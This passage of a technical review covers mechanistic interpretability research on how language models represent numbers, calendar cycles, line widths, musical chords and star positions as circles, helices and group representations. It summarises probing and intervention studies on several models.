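| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
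| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 31 |

In both cases, the average odd number lies 1 above the average even number, so the power at period 2 is the same. With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.65 separates the odd numbers from the even ones. With B = 10, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies only five of the eight correctly. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the best cut would get 501 right. With the same construction at T = 10, a linear probe can get at most 109 of the thousand last digits right, barely above the 100 expected from guessing.

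The example works because both terms lie along the same direction. If they were at right angles, a probe could ignore the second term however large it was. So whether a probe can read a remainder depends on the directions in which the embeddings vary, and a spectrum that sums power over all dimensions doesn't show them.

### The same peaks in different networks

Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They scored the probes by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect answers. For last digits, a κ of 85 per cent means the probe gets about 87 per cent of them right.

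All the networks had similar peaks, but their κ for last digits differed greatly. Muon and AdamW are two optimisers.

| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near chance |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time while updating a fixed-size memory. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but even the best direction in its embeddings separated the last digits about a hundred times less well. Separation here is the spread between the averages for each digit, relative to the spread around those averages. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised its κ to 39 for last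 digits and 85 for odd and even.

Among numbers with the same last digit, the variance of the LSTM's embeddings was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Residual connections reduced this ratio to 1,048. Fu and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on how well the best direction can separate the remainders for a given amount of power. For last digits and a ratio of 8,569, the two limits differ by a factor of about 77,000, so the height of the peak is a very poor predictor of whether a probe will work.

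Word2vec embeddings trained on the same text had clear peaks and a κ of 29.3 for last digits, so they contain some information about the remainder, but much less than the transformer's embeddings do.

### What makes the remainder readable

If the frequencies of numbers in the text produce the peaks, something else in the text must make a number's remainder readable from its embedding. Fu and colleagues used Muon to train the transformer with different kinds of information removed, and the peaks stayed nearly the same in every case.

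| Change | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| None (1,024 tokens of context) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers in each segment | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number in each segment | 45.0 |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens of context | 47.4 |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from elsewhere | 28.8 |
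| Every number replaced at random | chance |

In the rows with segments, the text was the same, but the model couldn't use information from one segment while processing another. With one number per segment, the model never processes two numbers together, yet κ still reaches 45.0. The words around a number must therefore carry information about its last digit, much as seasonal words keep the months in a circle even when the links between months are removed. The rise to 77.2 with eight numbers per segment suggests that relations between numbers also help, although longer segments also contain more words.

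Swapping, by contrast, preserves natural sequences of numbers but separates them from the words they belonged with. The score of 28.8 is well below the original but above zero, so sequences of numbers also carry some information.

The probes worked best for T = 2 and T = 10, with κ of 96.1 and 85.4, against 63.5 for T = 5. For T = 3, 7 and 9, κ was near zero. The remainder after division by 5 was harder to read than the last digit, even though the last digit determines it. A linear probe for T = 5 has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, which is difficult if the embeddings place them far apart.

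Eight published models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), did better. In all eight, κ was at least 98 for 2, 5 and 10. DeepSeek-V3 also reached 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. A number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder when divided by 7 or 9, so the base-10 pattern of round numbers can't explain these two results.

Being able to read a number's remainder from its embedding may also help a model learn arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on addition, the one pre-trained on the original text learned faster than the one pre-trained on random numbers. But this is weak evidence that remainders made the difference, because the second model also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

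### Sums with and without a remainder

Readable remainders can also come from training on addition alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits. The tokeniser splits these numbers into tokens of three digits. In 1,700 + 2,600, for example, the last tokens are 700 and 600. Their sum is 1,300, so the model has to output 300 and carry 1. Each token in the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry.

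With either optimiser, these models developed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and probes fitted to them were nearly perfect. Fu and colleagues also fitted a circular probe, which projects each number onto a plane and reads its last digit from the angle. It read the last digit correctly for 84 per cent of held-out numbers, so in these models the last digits do lie around a circle.

The results were different when every number and every answer fitted into a single token. The answers were at most 999, so no sum wrapped round and the task didn't require remainders. The peaks depended on the optimiser and the random starting weights, the linear probes stayed near chance, and the circular probe got 11 per cent right. With AdamW, one run grokked and another never generalised. In a further test on six-digit sums with two tokenisers, the remainders became readable when the tokeniser split the numbers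 into groups of three digits, but not when it made most of them single tokens.

This agrees with an earlier result by Zhou and colleagues. When they trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums of up to 520, where every number was a single token, the Fourier spectrum of its number embeddings had no sharp peaks. The model got 94.4 per cent of new sums right, compared with 99.7 per cent for the pre-trained version after further training on sums. The smaller GPT-2 improved from 54 to 100 per cent when they gave it pre-trained number embeddings and trained only the other weights.

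In addition modulo a prime, we can rename the numbers without changing the addition table and turn any non-zero frequency into any other. Modulo 1,000, every such renaming takes even numbers to even numbers, so the wave with period 2 keeps its period. The task can therefore favour particular periods, and these depend on how we write numbers. In base 15, Fu and colleagues found readable remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

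In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that a base needs factors without a common divisor, such as 2 and 5, so that addition splits into smaller independent problems. But Nanda and colleagues' network learned waves for addition modulo 113, which is prime, so waves don't always require such factors. The base-16 model may have learned similar waves, which probes for small remainders wouldn't detect.

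### Peaks and symmetry

A peak at period 10 can come from a single wave, such as cos(2πn/10), in one direction of the embeddings. Numbers ending in 3 and 7 then have the same value in that direction. If a perpendicular direction contains a sine wave with the same period and amplitude, the ten last digits are spread evenly around a circle and a linear probe can tell them apart. The summed spectrum has a peak in both cases, and the peaks are equally high if the single wave's amplitude is √2 times the circle's radius.

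If the relation between numbers depends only on their distance, no last digit is special and the cosine and sine have equal strength, so we would expect the embeddings to form a circle. Differences in how often numbers appear in text can instead produce a single direction that separates multiples of ten from other numbers. A peak in the Fourier spectrum therefore shows that something about the numbers repeats at regular steps, but not whether it is a property of each number or a relation between pairs.

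A wave in a model's embeddings therefore isn't enough to infer translation symmetry in the text. This doesn't undermine the explanation of the months, because the evidence for it goes beyond a peak. M* removes the effect of frequency, the Wikipedia table has the stripes the theory requires, and the months' leading waves come in pairs of similar strength.

The experiments on numbers show that co-occurrence helps make remainders readable, but they don't test whether co-occurrence depends only on distance. Rounding is one reason to doubt that it does. Woodin and colleagues point out that writers who round a number may put "nearly" or "over" in front of it. If these words appear more often with round numbers, 100 and 110 share an association that 103 and 113 lack, even though both pairs are ten apart. Averaging the entries of M* for numbers at each distance, as Storan and colleagues did for the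 months, would show how much of M* depends on distance alone.

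## Do language models compute with these circles and waves?

A circle can exist in a model's activations without helping the model do anything. GPT-2 represents the months on a circle, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 144 questions such as "Four months from January is", it answered 10 correctly, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing.

Researchers test whether a model uses a shape by changing its activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a prompt asks for the day two days after Monday. If they move the activation for "Monday" to Thursday's place on the weekday circle, a model that gets the day from the circle should answer "Saturday". If it still answers "Wednesday", it is getting the day from somewhere else.

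Even a successful intervention doesn't show how later layers use the point on the circle. They might add two days by rotating it two-sevenths of the way round. They might instead identify the point as Thursday and look up the answer, in which case any other arrangement of seven points would work equally well.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A single direction can't describe a circle, so the dictionary should contain many related directions spread around it. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, they inspected about 500 of 1,000 groups and found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000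 groups and found circles only for the days and months. Words for seasons also appeared on Mistral's month circle, with "winter" between December and January.

The interventions used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do calendar arithmetic. Mistral answered 125 of the 144 questions about months correctly, and Llama answered 143. On 49 similar questions about weekdays, Mistral got 31 right and Llama got 29.

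The researchers found the plane in which the activations at the day or month token best fit a circle, then moved a prompt's activation in that plane to the position of another day or month. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts to remove any other information about the day or month. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the information to the last token of the prompt.

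In layer 8 of Mistral, the weekday plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the fitted one, even though it didn't come from the same prompts. On average, it left the new answer's score 2.0 points above the original answer's, compared with 2.6 for the fitted plane.

These results show that the circle alone gives later layers enough information to determine which day the prompt mentions. But the experiment replaced the rest of the activation with an average, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the circle when the rest is intact.

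Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's weekday point to places inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the point's angle. This is consistent with calculation by rotation, but also with a lookup, because a rule that chooses the weekday whose direction is closest would also divide the plane into seven wedges.

### How Llama adds six months to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". They conclude that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. A rotation around the circle of months would give February without the intermediate 14.

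Their first evidence is the model's accuracy. It was right every time the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent of the time when the count passed December. A model that calculated by rotation should do equally well in both cases. However, Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that passed December in Engels and colleagues' test. That test used a different prompt, added at most 12 months instead of 24, and compared only the scores of month names. The accuracy pattern alone is therefore weak evidence about how the model calculates.

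Feucht and colleagues next looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They trained a search for a few directions in the activation that contain only one quantity, such as the starting month. For the months, eight of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. To test these directions, they replaced the values along them with values from another prompt. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October.

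The neurons of layer 18 appear to combine the starting month and the number of months. Just before those neurons, at the last token, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer 93 per cent of the time, and swapping the number of months did so 98 per cent of the time. Just after them, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer itself worked 85 per cent of the time. The same change happens at layer 18 when the model does ordinary addition, although the search separated the two inputs less cleanly there.

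### Swapping sums and months

If the model adds numbers to answer month questions, its intermediate results should be interchangeable with those from ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping them both ways, using the directions they had found separately for each task.

They first took the result from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a month question at layer 18, which made the model answer "February". Swaps at this layer worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

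They then inserted the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. Swaps like this produced the predicted number, here 14, in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as matches. The swaps never made the model output a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra hundred appears because the sums in month questions are small, so the model can answer them without representing the hundreds digit.

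The strongest evidence for the intermediate sum is that questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers after the swap. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both give March. They are the same point on a circle with twelve positions, so the activation must contain something besides the position on that circle.

The swaps also help to explain the model's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, the swap still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 20 + 10 = 30. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from turning a large sum into a month.

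The method worked less neatly for weekdays. The swaps fitted best if Monday counted as 5, but a later experiment worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Changing the sum with waves

The model's representation of the intermediate sum contains the base-10 waves found in number embeddings. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes to the sines and cosines of ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to calendar questions.

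For weekdays, they changed the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. For months, they also changed those with periods 20 and 50. The longer periods matter because waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at 2 (February) and 12 (December).

In "four months after March", the sum is 4 + 3 = 7, so setting the waves to their values for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers moved towards the intended month, but the results varied a lot between prompts. The method worked for most target months with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January".

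Feucht and colleagues also had to make the waves ten times as large as in the original activation. The experiment shows that the waves can control the answer at this size, but it gives less evidence about their influence at normal size. The researchers acknowledge that these waves alone may not fully override the later layers' computation.

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Switching off neurons gives better evidence about how the model normally works because it doesn't require enlarging the waves. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose outputs lie largely in the directions that contain the sum. Sixteen of them met the same criterion for months. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18.

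| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to 7 days | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Add 1 to 12 months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Add 1 to 24 hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Add two numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Without them, the model is still far more accurate than chance, so it must have other ways to get some of the answers.

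The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", because both involve 6 + 7. Each neuron's output affects the wave with the same period, and each group's outputs add up to a point near the correct angle for the sum.

The design of these neurons also suits the calculation. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. During the hour task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that responds mainly to the starting hour and another that responds mainly to the number of hours added. The small networks for modular addition add angles by multiplying waves in the two inputs.

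When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave less probability to the correct month and more to its neighbours. The other waves had already narrowed the answer to a few nearby months, and the period-2 wave helped separate odd sums from even ones.

The circle of months doesn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has combined the inputs. At the token that names the starting month, the circle is present throughout the network. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns 14 into February.

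### Do the two studies conflict?

The interventions themselves don't conflict, because they concern different tokens and stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues moved a point at the token for the month, before attention had copied the information to later tokens. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines that information with the number of months. The model could use the circle to recognise August, convert August to 8, and add 6. Neither study tested the conversion from the circle to the number.

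It is less clear how the models produce the answer. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at Mistral's last token after subtracting everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain separately. They suggested that the model might use a trigonometric method such as the clock or pizza algorithm. But the circle grew gradually between layers 19 and 29, and it could also appear if the model first computed an ordinary sum and then converted it to a weekday.

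Engels and colleagues' analysis of Llama 3 8B partly supports the account in which the model computes an ordinary sum. They explained the activations by adding one simple quantity at a time. In layer 21, after they had included the starting month, the number of months to add, and several waves for the answer, the sum before wrap-around explained another 8 per cent of the variance. If the model stored only the answer's position in the year, the sum would not have explained any more.

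But the same analysis found a circle for the answer in earlier layers than Feucht and colleagues did, with a weak one in layer 18 and a stronger one in layer 19. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different methods. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle only in the first five principal components, so they could have missed a small circle if other sources of variation were larger. Their evidence that layer 18 contains the sum is therefore stronger than their evidence that it lacks the circle.

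We also can't assume that Mistral uses Llama's method. Feucht and colleagues tested one model, and only on questions that count forwards. A model might use the circle differently to answer questions such as "How many months are there from July to September?"

### Adding with a helix

Ordinary addition is a clearer case of models using waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination a generalised helix, because a straight line combined with one circle makes a helix.

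They tested the description by replacing a number's activation with the helix's approximation of it. For the prompt "20 + 5 =", for example, replacing the activation for 20 with the helix vector for 30 should raise the score for 35. The table shows the largest average rise for several ways of describing the activation. Principal components and powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on) are baselines that use as many quantities as the helix.

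| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserves most of the effect and works better than the principal components. Without the straight line, the circles still produce a rise of 6.83, so the waves carry most of the useful information. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damages addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and it had no such effect.

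The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the models must have other useful information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. Their strongest evidence is that the last token contains a helix for the sum, and that inserting the fitted helix into another prompt helps restore the right answer.

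This evidence shows that the models use the waves, but it shows less about how the models combine them, because the clock and pizza algorithms can start from the same circles. A helix for the sum also shows the result of the calculation more directly than the steps that produced it. The study of 28 neurons in Llama partly explains how one model combines the waves.

### A curve that helps to break lines

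The best evidence that the geometry itself matters comes from a task without explicit arithmetic. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit on the line. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with the rippled curve on which it represents the number of characters since the last line break.

In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word needs ten more. The model correctly predicts a line break. The researchers could change this prediction by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for a different count, even when they changed only the six dimensions that contain the curve. Removing the curve's leading dimensions also made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly affected other predictions.

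The model represents the line width on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product of the count and width vectors is then large when the current line is nearly full, which makes the head attend to the previous line break.

A simplified version with exact waves shows why this works. Rotating a sine and cosine pair by the right angle changes the vector for i characters into the vector for i + e characters. Its inner product with the vector for width w then contains terms such as

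cos(ω(i + e − w)).

This is largest when i + e = w, so the head responds most strongly when e characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the head could multiply the count by the width, but the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head can't measure the remaining space precisely. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets, and their outputs trace a curve in two dimensions. It represents the length of the next word in directions roughly perpendicular to this curve, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

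Here the model compares positions by rotating the curves, so it uses their shape to compute as well as to tell positions apart. This evidence comes from one model, although T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar features for positions in open models.

### The origin of a shape and its use

The symmetry theory explains how the month circle can form, whether or not a model computes with it. Word embeddings computed from Wikipedia contain the circle, even though they have no later layers that could use it. GPT-2 also contains the circle but can't do calendar arithmetic, so the circle can form in a model that hasn't learned such arithmetic.

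A model may use the circle for only part of a task. Evidence from Llama suggests that the model can identify the starting month from a circle with a period of twelve, but does the addition with waves whose periods suit base-10 numbers. The symmetry of the calendar explains the circle but not the waves used for addition.

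## What do symmetries other than shifts produce?

The months lie on a circle because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence table almost unchanged. Other sets of words have other symmetries. For example, a musician can transpose a chord or turn it upside down, and the night sky can rotate about any axis. Storan and colleagues used the mathematics of groups to extend the theory to such cases. In this mathematics, Fourier modes are the simplest example of a wider family of patterns.

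### Rotating and reflecting a triangle

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to a single operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. An equilateral triangle has six such operations: rotations by 0°, 120° and 240°, and three reflections. Their order matters, because rotating by 120° and then reflecting puts the corners in different places from reflecting first. The twelve shifts of the months form a simpler group, because two shifts give the same result in either order.

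A group acts on a set of words if each operation sends every word to a word in the set, and doing two operations in a row has the same effect as doing their combination. For example, shifting the months by three sends January to April.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that doing two operations in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no choice of axes splits all the matrices into smaller blocks. The triangle's symmetry group has three irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every operation, and another assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. The third assigns each operation the 2 × 2 matrix for that rotation or reflection of the plane.

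Together these irreducible representations have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 matrix entries, as many as there are operations. The two totals match for every finite group if we allow complex numbers, so the entries give just enough patterns to build any list with one number per operation. For shifts on a ring, each irreducible representation assigns a single complex number to each shift, and the patterns are the Fourier modes.

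### The shift argument for any group

Storan and colleagues assume that M\* is invariant under the group, meaning that the entry for two words doesn't change when the same operation moves both. If exactly one operation takes any given word to any other, we can also pick a starting word and label every word by the operation that reaches it from there. The entry for words g and h then depends only on g⁻¹h, which on a ring is the difference h − g, so the kernel C is a function of this operation instead of a distance.

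The proof resembles the one for the ring. Take an irreducible representation ρ and multiply its matrices by the table. Writing h = gk gives

sum over h of C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h) = ρ(g) · [sum over k of C(k) ρ(k)].

The bracket is the same for every word. On a ring, it is a number, the eigenvalue of the wave. For a larger representation, it is a small matrix. If u is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, then each entry of ρ(g)u, read as a pattern across the words, is an eigenvector of M\* with eigenvalue λ.

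The embeddings therefore consist of matrix entries of the group's irreducible representations. The text determines λ, which sets the size of each pattern. If the matrices are 2 × 2 or larger, the text also determines which mixture of their columns appears, u, so it influences the shape slightly more than it does on a ring.

### Chords in Bach

Storan and colleagues tested the theorem on the 24 major and minor triads, which are chords of three notes. If we number the notes from C = 0 to B = 11, C major is 0, 4 and 7. Transposition adds the same number to all three notes. Inversion subtracts each note from a fixed number, which turns major chords into minor ones. Subtracting from 7, for example, gives 7, 3 and 0, which is C minor. There are twelve transpositions and twelve inversions, and for any two triads, exactly one of these 24 operations turns the first into the second. The operations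 combine like the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon.

Storan and colleagues used 371 Bach chorales, which contain about 24,000 chords. They counted the pairs of chords that occurred within three places of each other and calculated a 24 × 24 version of M\*. As with the months, they then replaced each set of entries that a symmetry requires to be equal with the set's average. The table shows how much of the variation these averages explained. Without any symmetry, M\* has 300 independent entries.

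| Assumed symmetry | Independent values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| The "PLR" group, another set of chord operations from music theory | 19 | 0.442 |
| Transposition and inversion, with dependence only on distance | 9 | 0.435 |

Inversion also requires minor chords to relate to one another as major chords do. This removes seven free values and lowers R² by only 0.008. The PLR group has as many free values but explains about half as much, so the number of values alone doesn't account for the good fit. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords reached an R² of 0.822.

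The last row shows that distance is too strict a condition for chords. Storan and colleagues argue that a true distance should stay the same whether one applies an operation before or after the others. That requirement would leave only two values for all 144 pairs of a major and a minor chord, whereas transposition and inversion allow twelve. The theorem requires the table to be invariant under the group, and dependence on distance is a special case of that invariance.

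The theorem predicts that the major chords lie on a circle in each leading plane, and the minor chords on another circle of the same radius. In the strongest plane, each semitone moves a chord by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, and 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, in the order C, G, D and so on, which is the circle of fifths. The angle between the major and minor circles depends on the mixture u, so the group alone doesn't determine it.

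The strongest wave here completes five cycles over the twelve notes rather than one, presumably because chords a fifth apart occur together in Bach far more often than chords a semitone apart. If we list the notes in fifths instead of semitones, the same wave completes one cycle.

The predicted and actual positions in this plane had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 after shuffling the chord names. The next two planes reached 0.94 and 0.80. As with the months, the symmetry guarantees these shapes, so the R² of 0.822 is the more informative result. The symmetry also helps when data are scarce. A table averaged over the 19 classes needed only 12 chorales to predict the embeddings of unseen chorales well, while the unaveraged table needed about 50.

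Lahnala and colleagues found the circle of fifths in 2021 in embeddings from about 89,000 popular songs, without deriving it. Storan and colleagues also found it in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, where the average cosine was 0.91. But they chose a layer where this pattern was strong, and they estimated the kernel from the model's activations instead of from chord counts. The result shows that the activations have roughly the right symmetry, but not that this symmetry came from the chord counts.

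### A map of the night sky

The stars were a harder test because the map came from large language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) studied 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Orion Nebula. They inserted each name into 25 prompts about what lies nearby, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the activations of seven open models at the last token.

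They then fitted a linear regression from the top eight principal components to each object's position on a sphere, and tested it on objects left out of the fit. In six models, the best layers gave an R² of 65 to 85 per cent and a median error of 12° to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the components do encode position, but coarsely. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did much worse.

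A flat star chart would explain the results less well than a sphere. A flat chart has an edge where the sky's version of longitude jumps from 360° to 0°, and the top eight components showed no sign of this jump. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence statistics could explain the sphere, but left the question open.

The theorem for chords doesn't apply directly to stars, because many rotations take one star to another. One can always add a turn about the axis through the second star, which leaves that star in place. Storan and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem. If the relation between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the embeddings consist of spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. There are three of degree 1, five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3. The three of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates, so they place the stars on a sphere.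 Higher degrees add finer detail, as the waves with two cycles a year do for the months. The theorem is exact only when objects cover the sphere evenly, so Storan and colleagues gave less weight to objects in crowded regions.

They reanalysed the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mainly of degree 1, the next four were mainly of degree 2, and degree 3 came after them. Degree 1 took up four components instead of three because a direction separating stars from constellations was mixed in. Five of the seven models had this order, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b had no clear order.

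Storan and colleagues present this as a correction to the claim that the objects lie on a sphere, but the degree-1 patterns still form that sphere, so the sphere is more accurately described as the first part of a larger structure. For Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after shuffling the objects. The procedure could pick the best-fitting directions from a slightly larger set of components, but it could do the same for the shuffled objects.

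The symmetry is less exact than for months or chords. In the five models, the angle between two objects explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in the Gram matrix. The map also depends on the prompt, and it almost disappeared from the top eight components with prompts such as "X was named after". This suggests another explanation. At the last token of a prompt about what lies near a star, the model is predicting a neighbour's name, and stars that are close together share many neighbours. Their activations could be similar because the likely answers are similar, even if the names' co-occurrence statistics had no rotational symmetry.

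The map is also much less accurate than the coordinates the models can give. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates and let the models reason first, the models placed most of the stars and other objects within 1° of their true positions. Even gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70 per cent of them that accurately.

### Astronomy books chosen for their geometry

Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text, starting with 24 old astronomy books. They kept only the four in which the entries of M\* correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Together, these four books contain 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse.

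In these books, the average cosine for degree 1 was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But the cosine of the angle between two objects is also the inner product of their degree-1 coordinates, so the selection rule favoured books whose tables already contained the pattern. The shuffled comparison doesn't correct for this. The selection affects the degree-2 result less, but that result is weak, with an average cosine of 0.39 when 95 per cent of the shuffled versions scored below 0.35.

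The books' small size could explain the weak match. Storan and colleagues simulated word counts from a table with perfect symmetry, and at the size of the real books the score for degree 1 usually fell between 0.27 and 0.56. They had to simulate 32 to 64 times as much text to match Mistral's score. The data are therefore compatible with the theory, but a language model is also trained on a huge amount of text other than star guides. In the 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia used for the months, the correlation with sky position was only 0.01, partly because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually refer to something else. The evidence that co-occurrence is the cause is therefore much weaker for the stars than for the months.

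### Networks that combine permutations

A network's task can also involve a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two operations from a group, a and b, and output their combination, ab. Modular addition is the special case in which the operations are shifts on a ring. Their main example was the group of 120 permutations of five objects, where the order of a and b can change the result.

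One proposed algorithm works for any finite group. In it, the network stores matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), which represent the inputs a and b, in its embeddings and multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For rotation matrices, the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), twice the score that networks use for modular addition.

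In the main network, two irreducible representations accounted for almost all the variation in the embeddings. One is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The other is the standard representation, which assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the entries of the standard representation's matrix ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing among 120 answers. Across 50 networks with different starting weights, the sign and standard representations were the most common, but the networks differed in which representations they used and how many.

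In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it uses a different algorithm. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, each neuron sorts permutations into cosets. A typical coset is the set of all permutations that move a given object to a given position.

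Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position m to position 5. The combination moves object 1 to position 5 only if k = m. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible positions k, assigns the same values with the opposite sign to m, and adds the two. The total is zero only if k = m. Since a ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Tests for all 25 pairs of object and position are more than enough to identify the answer.

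Stander and colleagues trained 128 such networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99 per cent of the neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. As the coset account predicts, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed the sign of both inputs to every neuron, but fell to zero when they reversed only one.

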